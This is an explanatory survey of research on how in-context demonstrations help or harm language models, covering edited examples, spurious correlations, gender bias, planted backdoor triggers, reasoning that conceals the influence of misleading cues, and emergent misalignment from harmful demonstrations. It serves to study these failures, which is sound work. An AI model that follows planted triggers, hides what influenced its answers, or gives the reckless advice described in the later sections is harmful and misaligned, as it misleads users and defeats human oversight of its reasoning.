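Qiu and colleagues changed the inputs of demonstrations and kept every label correct. For sentiment, they used SST-2 film reviews with edits that reverse the meaning. For example, a positive sentence beginning "I can say" becomes "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and its label changes to "negative". Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and repeated the instruction to do sentiment analysis. The queries were unedited reviews.

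As a control, they replaced the demonstrations' inputs with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." These are the average accuracies over 100 random draws, with all 32 demonstrations replaced in the last two columns:

| Model | No demonstrations | Original | Edited, correct labels | Irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
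| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B would have done far better with no demonstrations. The paper's text describes its fall as starting from 98.2%, but that is the zero-shot score. Irrelevant sentences lowered its score by less than four points, so the edited reviews must do more harm than an interruption would. The largest recent models hardly changed, but they had perfect scores, so the test is too easy to show smaller effects in them. The test is also small, with probably about 110 queries, since the zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110.

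Leaving a few demonstrations unedited prevented most of the damage. Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.4% with a quarter of its demonstrations edited, 96.6% with half and 90.9% with three-quarters. Its score fell steeply only when the last eight originals were edited too.

### Negation or label balance

Qiu and colleagues argue that the edited examples make the reversal of meaning look like part of the task. A prompt full of sentences that pair "wonderful" with "negative" resembles one with flipped labels, at least for a model that gives little weight to "can't". The model may carry the reversal over to ordinary reviews. Llama-3.1-8B classified 93.6% of edited queries correctly without demonstrations, so it can handle negation, and the prompt must change how the model uses the words.

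In another test, low proportions of edited sentences did less harm when those sentences looked less like the originals. This supports the idea that close resemblance matters, and it also fits the circuit that Gao and Gao traced.

But the balance of labels could also explain much of this pattern. The edits change the labels, and the published example turns praise into criticism. If most of the edits go in that direction, "positive" becomes rarer as the edited share rises and may almost vanish at 100%. Liu found that base models never chose the right answer when all eight demonstrations had a different label from it. A model that stopped predicting "positive" would score about 50% on a balanced test, close to Llama-2-7B's 56.9%. Its accuracy would fall sharply only once the original positive examples were gone.

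Qiu and colleagues report no control for label balance, and the irrelevant sentences would serve as one only if they came with the same mixture of labels. Measuring accuracy separately for each label would help to decide between the explanations. A learned reversal should cause errors on both positive and negative reviews, while a missing "positive" label should cause errors almost only on positive ones. Another test would use equal numbers of demonstrations with negated praise and negated criticism, such as "I can't say this film is dull" labelled "positive".

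The results on edited queries are also inconclusive. Edited demonstrations beat the originals on these queries in 11 of 15 models. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 79.1% with no demonstrations, 37.3% with the original ones and 99.2% with the edited ones. This is an example of how the usefulness of demonstrations depends on the queries, but a lopsided set of labels could also help if the labels of the edited queries leaned the same way. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, edited demonstrations lowered accuracy on edited queries from 39.2% to 15.8%, which neither explanation predicts.

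The position of the edited demonstrations also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With 24 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B scored about 78% when the edited ones came last and 81% when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97% when they came last and 83% when they came first. Qiu and colleagues describe such differences with an effective share m, the fraction of its total weight that the model gives to edited demonstrations. If the model weighs all 32 equally, m is 24/32, or 75%. If it gives each of the eight originals half as much weight as an edited one, m rises to 24/28, or 86%. Qiu and colleagues did not measure m directly, so they use it more to describe the results than to test the explanation.

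### Distracting facts in logic and arithmetic

Label balance cannot explain the logic results, because there the edits left every answer unchanged. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but kept the worked reasoning. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations. On the hardest of three levels, the average accuracies over five runs included these:

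| Model | No demonstrations | Original | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

These losses are much smaller than those on sentiment, and on easy problems accuracy barely changed. Three of the five models still did better with the edited demonstrations than with none, by several points or much more. For those models, the edited demonstrations were less useful than the originals but not harmful by the definition above. Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, did slightly worse with demonstrations than without any, even when they were clean and correct.

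Larger models are usually less sensitive to irrelevant details in correct demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues tested three Llama-2 models on arithmetic word problems, adding irrelevant numbers to all 16 demonstrations. On complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger models held steady. On simple problems, though, the largest model lost about six points and the middle one lost none.

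### Worked solutions and reasoning models

A demonstration for a hard mathematics problem usually includes a full worked solution. Reasoning models already write long solutions, and developers have been wary of showing them worked examples. DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without demonstrations because it suspected that they lowered performance, and OpenAI advised against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models.

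In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether demonstrations lowered accuracy simply because they were poor. For each question, they retrieved long, high-quality solutions that R1 had written to the most similar problems. They tested five open models with up to 32 billion weights. On AIME 2025, which has 30 competition problems, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three. Two of the models had been trained on R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation.

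Individual failures suggest two causes. One is copying an irrelevant step. For example, one demonstration and its question both involved arranging the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18, and the model copied this step into a problem about divisibility by 22. The other cause is failing to adapt a good method. Another demonstration listed pairs of neighbours that could not occur together. Its question ruled out only three chosen chairs in a row, but the model still forbade pairs. These cases show that such errors happen, but not how much of the total loss they cause.

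Wang and colleagues separate two points at which demonstrations D can interfere. With x as the question, z as the written reasoning and y as the answer,

**P(z, y | x, D) = P(z | x, D) · P(y | x, z, D)**

In one experiment, a model wrote its reasoning with a demonstration in the prompt, but the demonstration was removed before the model gave its answer. The demonstration could then affect the answer only through the reasoning. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed in the prompt but still below the zero-shot score, so some of the harm must occur while the model reasons.

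Their fuller remedy has the model compare the two problems, write down which techniques carry over, and solve the new problem without seeing the demonstration's solution. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 42.0% to 48.0%. However, the method processes the question three times. Taking the most common of three ordinary answers gave 46.7%, so only 1.3 points of the gain might come from the demonstrations.

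Choosing similar problems may have caused part of the harm. Chung and colleagues compared the most similar demonstrations with the least similar ones on five models. Similar demonstrations worked better for sorting bank customers' requests but worse for number theory, questions about detective novels, and geometry, where two problems can sound alike but need different methods.

Chung and colleagues also found that reasoning models can benefit from more worked solutions. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. With its thinking mode off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 solutions. Models without such a mode often got worse with more solutions. The gain from 16 to 128 counts against the idea that each extra solution makes a reasoning model worse, but it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because it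 doesn't establish that 128 solutions are better than none.

### Format and hidden changes

Some of the benefit researchers once attributed to worked solutions came from the scoring script. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and MATH. The usual script for GSM8K took the last number in a response as the answer. Models without demonstrations tended to put the answer in a box, as the prompt asked, and the script often missed it. Demonstrations taught them to end in the expected way. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the script, strong models generally did as well or better without demonstrations.

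Weaker models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, still gained from worked solutions after the correction. For the strong Qwen2.5 models, even solutions from R1 brought little or no improvement. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" also had little effect, especially on the largest model.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The demonstrations therefore changed whether the answer was right on 183 problems, about 14% of the test. This suggests that they affected the model's reasoning without helping on average, contrary to Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* also found that enough worked examples shift a model's decisions away from its prior, and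 that misleading ones make its answers unstable.

Demonstrations seem to help a model less if it already reasons before answering. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models judged how difficult texts were to read. When they gave a score directly, one example per level improved the agreement between their ranking and the true one by 0.080, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For models with built-in reasoning, the same examples improved agreement by only 0.016.

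Base models differ because many need demonstrations to produce a usable solution at all. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500. Its evaluation omitted demonstrations on harder problems because the examples could limit how long a model reasoned. Without them, some base models still did well, but others, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse.

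## Misleading patterns and planted examples

How a demonstration relates to the query and to the other demonstrations can also affect whether it misleads a model. In *DECODINGTRUST*, Wang and colleagues ran the first broad test of this, using counterfactual examples, spurious correlations and planted triggers. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the kinds of failure now matter more than the exact scores.

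### Three kinds of pattern in one task

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. Take the premise "The critic believed that the chef resigned" and the hypothesis "The chef resigned". The right answer is "does not follow", because the critic may be wrong. Demonstrations could mislead a model about this query in three ways:

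| Pattern | What the demonstrations contain | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual example | "The critic knew that the chef resigned", with the same hypothesis and the label "follows" | The model copies the label of a nearly identical text |
| Spurious correlation | Many premises of the form "someone knew that…", all with the label "follows" | The model treats every clause after "that" as true |
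| Planted trigger | An irrelevant marker that an attacker adds to some examples and pairs with "follows" | The model answers "follows" whenever a query contains the marker |

A counterfactual example is a near-copy of the query with a small edit that changes the correct label. It is correctly labeled, and it isolates the word that decides the answer. Correctly labeled examples can also create a spurious correlation when the examples that would contradict it are missing. A planted trigger usually involves wrong labels.

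Spurious correlations are less likely to arise by accident in prompts with more demonstrations. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as a mention of dessert, occurs in half of all reviews regardless of their label. The chance that it occurs in every positive demonstration and no negative one is 1/2ᵏ for k demonstrations. Out of 100 such features, about six would match the labels perfectly in a prompt with four demonstrations, but only 0.4 on average with eight and 0.0015 with 16. Adding demonstrations does not, however, remove correlations that hold across the whole pool of examples.

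### Near-copies with the opposite label

Language models tend to repeat text, so Wang and colleagues suspected that a model might copy the label of a counterfactual example. They compared prompts with 16 random demonstrations to prompts that also had a counterfactual of the query at the end. One task was to tell sentences like "Valerie hopes to disgust Jacqueline" from sentences like "Valerie proved to disgust Jacqueline". Linguists call the first kind "control", because Valerie does the hoping as well as the disgusting. The results for this task were:

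| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 53% |
| 16 random | 52% | 54% |
| One counterfactual | 53% | 91% |
| 16 random and one counterfactual | 84% | 87% |

Sixteen random demonstrations barely helped GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but adding the counterfactual raised GPT-4's accuracy from 54% to 87%. Both models also improved on three other grammar tasks. On natural language inference, GPT-4 stayed at about 90% with or without the counterfactual, and GPT-3.5 improved slightly.

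These results rule out simple copying, which would have pushed accuracy far below 50%, but they are weaker evidence that the models learned the grammatical rule. In a task with two labels, the counterfactual always has the opposite label to the query, so a model could get every answer right by finding the text that nearly matches the query and choosing the other label. The experimenters also needed to know a query's answer to pick its counterfactual, and someone using a model in practice would not know it. A harder test would give the model near-copies of the query with both labels.

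In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the film reviews that hurt accuracy had also been minimally edited and given new labels, but they replaced the ordinary demonstrations and were not near-copies of the query.

### Sentence types that go with one label

To test the effect of spurious correlations, Wang and colleagues used six types of sentence from HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts in natural language inference. Each prompt had eight examples of one type, all with the same label, and eight ordinary examples with the other label. The test set had 1,000 queries for each label, all of the same type, so the type did not predict the label.

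A model that gives the same answer to every query would still score 50% on this test. Wang and colleagues therefore also reported the accuracy gap between the two classes:

**gap = |accuracy on "follows" queries − accuracy on "does not follow" queries|**

The gap is 0 for a model that does equally well on both classes and 100 points for one that always gives the same answer.

The clearest failure involved the "Verb" type, which includes sentences like the one about the critic. Without demonstrations, GPT-4 scored 58%, with a gap of 84 points between its accuracy on the two classes. Since the classes were the same size, it must have got about 100% of one class right and 16% of the other. When the demonstrations linked this sentence type to "does not follow", accuracy fell to 51% and the gap rose to 98 points, or about 100% and 2%. GPT-4 was then giving nearly every query the same answer, but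 most of this bias was already present without demonstrations.

GPT-3.5 started with almost the same results, at 59% accuracy and a gap of 81 points, but the same kind of demonstrations raised its accuracy to 78% and cut the gap to 30 points. The two models probably began with opposite biases, which the gap doesn't show because it is an absolute value. Biased demonstrations would then push both models towards the label they show, which would help the model that was biased towards the other label. This would also explain why demonstrations that linked the type to "follows" raised GPT-4's accuracy to 67% but lowered GPT-3.5's to 56%.

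For most other sentence types, the biased demonstrations did little harm. These are the accuracies for four of the six types, with demonstrations that linked the type to "does not follow":

| Sentence type | GPT-3.5, none | GPT-3.5, biased | GPT-4, none | GPT-4, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause (one of two types) | 91% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
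| Prepositional phrase | 89% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Verb | 59% | 78% | 58% | 51% |

GPT-4 seems to have learned something useful from one-sided examples when it could already do the task well. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is easier to mislead with spurious correlations than GPT-4, although the "Verb" row shows the opposite.

A more capable model can also do worse because it picks up a misleading pattern that a weaker model misses. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 loses $89 on average, so taking it is a bad decision even if the person wins. In the demonstrations, every good bet won and every bad one lost. Smaller models answered more or less at random, while larger models of the time judged bets by their outcome and were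 consistently wrong on queries where a good bet lost or a bad one won.

Correlations that occur naturally in a dataset seem to do much less damage. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights and their instruction-tuned Alpaca versions. They took demonstrations either from datasets with known shortcuts or from datasets designed to exclude them, and always tested on the second kind. The choice of demonstrations made little difference to these models, but the same choice of training data made a large difference to smaller models that they fine-tuned.

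This is compatible with the results on HANS. A shortcut that holds for most of a large dataset may be barely visible in a few examples, whereas Wang and colleagues' shortcuts held for all eight examples of a type. Weber and colleagues also balanced the labels and drew new demonstrations for each query, so an unlucky set could affect only one answer. If someone reuses a single prompt for thousands of queries, an unlucky set could affect all of the answers.

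### Learning and unlearning a length bias

Length is an easy pattern to introduce by accident, for example if angry customers write longer reviews than happy ones. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets with two labels each. As demonstrations, they used the longest examples of one label and the shortest of the other, usually 16 in all. When they sorted the queries into six groups by length, accuracy was lower for queries whose length did not match that of the demonstrations with the same label.

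The bias generally appeared at about eight demonstrations and grew as Schoch and Ji added more, even though the difference in length was larger in prompts with fewer demonstrations, which contained only the most extreme examples. The number of demonstrations therefore seems to matter more than the size of the difference. On HANS, an average difference of about three tokens was enough to produce a bias. Model size had no consistent effect on the bias, but the comparison only included models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

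Demonstrations could also counteract a length bias learned in fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 examples with a biased length distribution, then gave them 16 demonstrations. Randomly chosen demonstrations largely cancelled the bias, while demonstrations with the opposite link between length and label replaced it with a bias in the other direction. Correcting a bias therefore calls for representative demonstrations rather than ones equally skewed the other way.

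Other studies have also found that demonstrations can weaken a shortcut that a model already uses. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from details about their lives. Without demonstrations, some models gave too much weight to details that predicted grades poorly. When the prompt included other students and their grades, every model was more accurate and its predictions tracked hours of study more closely. The models' written reasoning suggests that they looked for the most similar students in the prompt and used their grades as a guide, so they may not have worked out which details mattered.

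*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) found a similar but incomplete improvement in extracting social information from clinical notes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model often reported drug use when a note mentioned only alcohol. The rate of these false positives fell from 66.2% with no demonstrations to 45.5% with up to eight. Telling the model to reason step by step reduced it more than the demonstrations did, to 33.8%.

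### Gender in the demonstrations

Spurious correlations can also involve gender or race. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked older open models, including OPT and Llama 2, to label the emotion in sentences as joy, anger, sadness or fear. Each sentence had a name or pronoun that indicated the person's gender or race. The researchers chose demonstrations in four different ways.

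The most striking example is an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights. Without demonstrations, it recognised sadness in 52% of the sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With demonstrations, it recognised sadness in 88% of those about women but only 42% of those about men, and labelled more than half of the sad sentences about men as fear. Every method of selecting demonstrations sometimes produced prompts that were accurate overall but strongly biased.

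This example overstates the typical effect. Guo and colleagues chose this model because its results varied the most, and each percentage probably comes from only about 25 sentences. Their claim that demonstrations amplify bias is mainly about the worst result over several random draws of demonstrations. Changing the demonstrations adds variation that a zero-shot prompt lacks, so the worst draw can be more biased than the zero-shot prompt even if the average draw is not.

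Their proposed repair, called ReBE, adds a few trainable vectors to the start of the prompt and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Training minimises

**L = α · L_accuracy + (1 − α) · L_bias**

where α sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. The bias term brings the model's representations of "He feels happy" and "She feels happy" closer together, and pushes "He feels happy" and "He feels sad" apart. The model should then rely on the emotion rather than the person's gender.

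With randomly chosen demonstrations, ReBE reduced the OPT model's worst gap in recognition between men and women from 47 to 32 points, while average accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. For this model, choosing relevant and varied demonstrations narrowed the gap more, to 27 points without ReBE and 25 with it. ReBE also requires access to the model's internals and a training set with gender labels, which makes it less convenient than ordinary in-context learning.

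Newer models show a related effect with images. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, with up to eight demonstrations. They measured bias as the error rate on pictures of men minus the error rate on pictures of women. In one task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a person at work. MiniCPM-o 2.6 started at −27.5 points, meaning it made more errors on women. After eight demonstrations of only women, its score was +27.2.

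Part of this large swing occurs because demonstrations that all show women also all have the answer "her", so the prompt contains only one label. Liu found that one-sided labels can have a drastic effect even when gender plays no role. Captions are a better test of a subtler influence, and there the effect was much smaller. For Phi-3.5-vision, the bias after eight demonstrations was −1.9 points with only men and +2.1 with only women. A standard measure of how well captions match their images barely changed, so checking caption quality would not have revealed the shift. Qwen3-VL was largely resistant in captioning but not in choosing pronouns.

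Choosing demonstrations by their similarity to the query did not remove the gender bias, because the pool of captioned images had about twice as many men as women. When Xiang and colleagues balanced the pool, the bias fell only partly for some models, since the most similar images could still be mostly of one gender. They found that the gender of the people in the demonstrations had no effect on general questions about images in the three models they tested, and conclude that it matters only when the answer involves gendered language.

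### Training a model to resist shortcuts

A model could also learn during training to ignore shortcuts in its demonstrations. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried this with an 80-million-parameter transformer. It had to tell water birds from land birds in images where the background usually matched the bird. In each class, 10% of the demonstrations had the other background, so a prompt with 512 demonstrations contained about 51 counterexamples to the shortcut.

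Ordinary training failed in two ways. The model memorised the difference between the birds and ignored its demonstrations, and it did worse on birds with an unusual background. Harutyunyan and colleagues made two main changes:

1. They shuffled the numbers that represent each image, with a new shuffle for every training prompt. A memorised rule then no longer worked, so the model had to use the demonstrations.
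2. They kept the shortcut in the demonstrations but removed it from the training queries. Relying on the background then led to errors, which training could correct.

The resulting model did better than standard training methods, including one designed to protect the worst-performing group. But it had learned to ignore one background signal rather than shortcuts in general. When Harutyunyan and colleagues made that signal much stronger, the model got every bird with a typical background right and every bird with an unusual one wrong.

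Training on many artificial tasks with different shortcuts worked better. The new model handled unfamiliar tasks of the same kind and did well on the original bird images, but it also failed on the version with the strong background signal. The method also needs training data that identifies the shortcut. This requirement is hard to avoid because a prompt without counterexamples doesn't show which feature the label refers to.

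### Planted triggers

Wang and colleagues tested planted triggers on film reviews, using four kinds of trigger in three set-ups. GPT-4 followed the trigger more often than GPT-3.5 in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the most successful combination, GPT-4 gave the attacker's label to 97% of the reviews that contained the trigger, while GPT-3.5 did so for 22%. GPT-4's accuracy on reviews without the trigger was still 95%.

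Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's greater ability to follow patterns. GPT-4 also picked up triggers based on sentence structure or writing style, which GPT-3.5 mostly missed. In some cases, GPT-3.5 followed the trigger less reliably and also became less accurate on ordinary reviews, perhaps because the planted examples confused it. A comparison of two models that differ in many undisclosed ways cannot establish a general trend, but it does suggest that better pattern-following can reduce robustness. A planted rule is as consistent as the real one, so a model that learns well from demonstrations can learn both.

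Written reasoning does not reliably prevent this. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave three reasoning models easy multiple-choice questions as demonstrations, with an irrelevant mark beside each correct option. The query had the same mark beside an option that could be wrong. In one response, a Gemini model wrote that its calculation gave a different answer but that it should choose the marked option. Across all the cues in the study, which included an expert's opinion as well as misleading demonstrations, the models switched to the suggested answer about 10% to 30% of the time. Unrelated changes and randomness accounted for 1% to 5%.

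When the mark changed their answer, the three models' reasoning mentioned its influence in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the best model without such training. Chua and Evans also included the test question itself among the demonstrations, with the wrong label, and warned that some labels might be wrong. The Gemini reasoning model's reasoning mentioned the influence of that demonstration in about half of the cases where the model switched its answer. A person who checks a model's reasoning would therefore catch some of these errors but miss many others.

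Research on deliberately manipulated demonstrations now extends beyond classification. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) found that even mildly biased examples can distort a whole table of generated data.

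## Demonstrations that change behaviour outside their own task

In some models, demonstrations of bad behaviour on one narrow subject lead to harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after demonstrations of reckless advice on another subject, a Gemini model told a person who felt isolated abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

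### The effect in fine-tuned models

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, in models they had fine-tuned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) quotes rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the experimenters had fixed in advance.

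Training on insecure code had much less effect when the requests presented the code as teaching material. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way still gave misaligned answers if the questions contained cues from its training, which work much like a planted trigger. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when three of those questions mentioned fishing, seafood or the sea, 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

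### Demonstrations and documents

Afonin and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, reported the same effect from demonstrations alone, with no change to the weights. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made it stronger. An automatic judge scored their models' answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reported that this judge agreed with one human annotator on 91% of answers, and with another on 93%, when deciding whether an answer was misaligned.

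A prompt with harmful demonstrations exposes the model to harmful text and also sets up a series of questions and answers that the model is supposed to continue. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. It presented eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports in one of two forms. In the demonstration form, each answer followed its question, and the prompt ended with a new question. In the document form, the same answers appeared word for word, without their questions, as excerpts for the model to consult.

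The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro and 64 questions. For each topic, Liu and colleagues drew ten separate sets of eight harmful answers and collected one response per question, which gave 640 responses in each form. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if

**alignment < 30 and coherence ≥ 50**

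The coherence rule keeps gibberish from counting as malice. Incoherent responses stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned.

The 64 questions are not all unrelated to the demonstrations, since some concern quick money, physical risk or medical safety. Liu and colleagues therefore also analysed a stricter set of 35 questions, which they chose without looking at the results:

| Topic and questions | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap (points) |
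|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, all 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| Finance, strict 35 | 28.6% | 1.1% | 27.4 |
| Sports, all 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |
| Sports, strict 35 | 31.4% | 1.4% | 30.0 |

The gap was almost as large on the stricter set, so most of it cannot come from questions that resemble the demonstrations. Its size depended on which harmful answers the prompt contained. Across the ten sets of answers, it ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports, but it was always positive. If the form made no difference, the probability that all ten gaps would have the same sign would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

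Some of the 35 questions are close variants of each other, but sorting them into 16 families and weighting each family equally still left gaps of about 27 and 28 points. Liu and colleagues then tried 35 new questions with four different layouts and found gaps of 51 to 68 points. The rates were higher partly because these questions came from sets designed to bring out bad traits. Documents produced no misaligned answers in seven of the eight combinations of layout and topic, but in the eighth 11.4% of answers were misaligned, so the document form is not always harmless.

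### Checking the automatic judge

Two people labelled 320 responses from the main experiment, 80 from each combination of topic and form, without knowing which form had produced them. A third person settled the six cases where they disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 between the two annotators and 0.87 between the judge and the final human labels. The judge flagged 85% of the responses that the human annotators considered misaligned and about 1% of the others. By the human labels, 31.3% of the sampled finance responses and 26.3% of the sampled sports responses were misaligned with demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% with documents.

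A second check covered 80 responses from the follow-up experiments, deliberately oversampling difficult cases. One person confirmed all 14 responses that the judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed, all from prompts that included an instruction to continue the harmful behaviour. The reported rates for those prompts are probably too low, but one person's ratings of an unrepresentative sample are not enough to estimate by how much.

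### Differences between models

Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap for finance, at 10.9 points. When the demonstrations stated false beliefs instead of giving harmful advice, its gap was 12.5 points, compared with 16.4 for Gemini. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either form.

These zeros come from a short screening test with 32 responses per condition. Even if the responses were independent, a model that misbehaves 9% of the time would show no misbehaviour in 32 responses about one time in 20, so the test could easily miss an effect as small as Kimi's. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is also weaker because the model judged its own responses. Still, an effect as large as Gemini's would almost certainly have shown up.

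Liu and colleagues also tested open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found no consistent advantage for demonstrations, even with 128 of them. Most of these models refused or became incoherent. Emergent misalignment from demonstrations is a serious failure in some models, but there is little evidence that it is a general property of in-context learning.

### Which features of the prompt matter

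Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including the heading, the presence of questions and whose words the answers appear to be. Liu and colleagues changed these features separately, using one set of finance answers and 128 responses from Gemini per condition:

| How the prompt presents the harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
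| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once the answers were labelled as bad or as someone else's. Documents became more harmful than demonstrations when the prompt included a request to imitate them. The last two rows are less surprising than the first, because a model that behaves badly after a request to imitate bad behaviour may just be following instructions, whereas ordinary demonstrations contain no such request.

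The instruction to continue did not cause misaligned answers by itself. Liu and colleagues wrote safe documents of nearly the same length and repeated the test on the 35 strict questions. With the instruction, harmful documents led to misaligned answers 54.3% of the time for both finance and sports, while safe documents never did. Without it, harmful documents led to misaligned answers 0% of the time for finance and 1.4% for sports.

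A similar pattern appeared when the model retrieved the documents itself. Gemini received the same retrieved mixture of safe and harmful texts, presented either as evidence or as behaviour to follow. On questions about the documents' topics, presenting the texts as behaviour to follow raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. The effect on other subjects was weaker, and for finance it was not statistically significant.

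Another experiment used real conversation histories instead of text that described them. The harmful answers appeared either as the assistant's own earlier turns or as the output of a software tool that it had called. The final message was either neutral or asked the model to continue in the same way. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers with each kind of message:

| Model and topic | Assistant turns: neutral, continue | Tool outputs: neutral, continue |
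|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8%, 52.4% | 0%, 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0%, 45.7% | 1.0%, 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0%, 35.2% | 0%, 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0%, 19.0% | 0%, 1.9% |

Gemini followed either source, while Grok mostly followed only what looked like its own past behaviour. The difference in Grok was large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the experiment used only three sets of harmful answers and seven groups of questions.

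### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a narrow example would affect unrelated answers. One idea from fine-tuning, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, is that training on bad data happens to shift weights that also govern other behaviour. This cannot explain the effect of demonstrations, which leave every weight unchanged. Three other explanations can:

| Explanation | What should strengthen the effect | What should weaken it |
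|---|---|---|
| The model infers a persona from the examples | More examples, or a direct description of the persona | Attributing the answers to someone else |
| The model continues a pattern of behaviour | Any sign that the text is there to be continued | Presenting the text as information |
| Following the context wins over safety training | Instructions to put the context first | Stronger safety training, or a higher-priority instruction |

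*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, bad examples are evidence about what the assistant is like, much as demonstrations are evidence about the task in Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account.

A generally reckless adviser is more likely to give reckless financial advice than a careful one is. If the model assigns a higher probability to the text it is writing being a reckless adviser's, its answers about loneliness will become reckless too. This also explains why labelling the answers as other people's removed the effect.

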